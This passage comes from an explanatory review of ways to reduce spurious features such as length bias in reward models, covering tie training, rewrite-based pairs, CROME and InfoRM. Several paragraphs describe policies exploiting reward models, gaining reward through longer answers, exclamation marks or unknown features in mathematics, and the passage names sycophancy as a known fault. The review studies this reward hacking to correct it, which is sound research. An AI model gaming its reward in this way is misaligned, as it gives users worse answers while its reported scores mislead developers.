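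A language model asked to change only an answer's style may also change its content. Srivastava and colleagues tried using paraphrases to make ties, which are pairs of answers labeled as equally good, but they warn that paraphrasing can accidentally alter quality. They also tried rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one. This second method gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties made by pairing answers with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. All the versions with ties did better than a version without them, so imperfect ties were still useful.

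Pairing answers with unrelated questions avoids rewriting, but a large network can recognise that both answers are off topic and could learn to ignore length only then. This can't happen in the linear examples, which have a single weight for length. Liu and colleagues' policies gave shorter answers, which suggests that their reward model also applied what it learned from off-topic answers to ordinary ones, at least for length.

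Rewrites can also carry the habits of the model that wrote them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found this problem when a single pair of models wrote every answer. Using several models should help. CROME already has some protection, because a rewrite wins when it improves the answer and loses when it makes the answer worse. If the two cases are equally common, being a rewrite doesn't predict winning, but a habit that appears only in improved versions, such as extra length, would still predict it.

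### Who decides what is irrelevant

Whether two answers seem equally good depends on which features the rater values. Suppose the raters who give quality a weight of 1.4 and length a weight of 0.5 also decide which pairs are ties. They will rate an answer that is one unit longer as equal to a shorter one that is 0.36 units better, since 1.4 × 0.36 is about 0.5. Training on such ties pulls the model towards the same trade-off between length and quality, which preserves the bias.

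The commenter who raised the problem of low-effort judges suggests using more careful judges for ties, whose assessments might correlate at 0.95 with real quality instead of 0.8. Such ties would reduce the weight on features that impress only at first glance. The post's author agrees that this would help, but says it cannot make the model more accurate than the careful judge. Careful judgments are expensive, but tie training may need relatively few of them, since the post reports substantial reductions in spurious weight with only 10% ties.

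The author also thinks it is safer to ask judges whether two answers are equal than which one is slightly better. If judges can't declare a tie between nearly equal answers, they may choose the longer or more confident one, and those choices would add the bias that developers want to remove.

Selecting ties by margin makes these judges' mistakes more harmful. A large margin between answers judged equal may mean that the model is responding to something irrelevant, or to a real difference in quality that the judge missed. In the second case, training on the pair teaches the model to ignore quality. *Selective Tie Learning* largely avoids this problem by constructing its own ties, so the differences between the answers are known. The borrowed-answer method and CROME also favour new pairs on which an existing model disagrees with the label, so they carry the same risk when a label is wrong.

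### From better scores to safer policies

A reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to the policy it produces. InfoRM's accuracy on mathematical pairs was less than two points below that of the ordinary reward model, yet its policy solved about 20 percentage points fewer problems. InfoRM had resisted the planted phrase fairly well in the dialogue experiment, losing 4.0 points where the ordinary model lost 11.4, but resistance to that one known feature did not protect it from whatever its policy exploited in mathematics.

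Most of the other evidence comes from milder optimisation. Choosing the best of 64 answers moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. In CROME's main test of this kind, which used at most 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selection for 45% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's for 22%, but a language model judge may share some of the biases under test. The split internal state's results on mathematics problems are stronger evidence, because the researchers could check the answers and the policy's real performance rose with its reward throughout training.

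Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measured a policy's answers before and after training on labels from various reward models. Training with an ordinary reward model increased the average length from 1,323 to 1,538 tokens. One length correction reduced it to 1,194, below the starting length, but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66. The paper's own method, which adjusts several features inside the reward model, avoided the increase in exclamation marks but reduced the length only to 1,511.

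Tie training has not yet had a comparable test. The hotel and emoji experiments used a one-billion-parameter language model and correlations the researchers had planted. Moya and colleagues checked which of two options the model preferred, but did not train a policy to exploit a tie-trained reward model. The blog post lists larger models, real preference data and known faults such as sycophancy as next steps.
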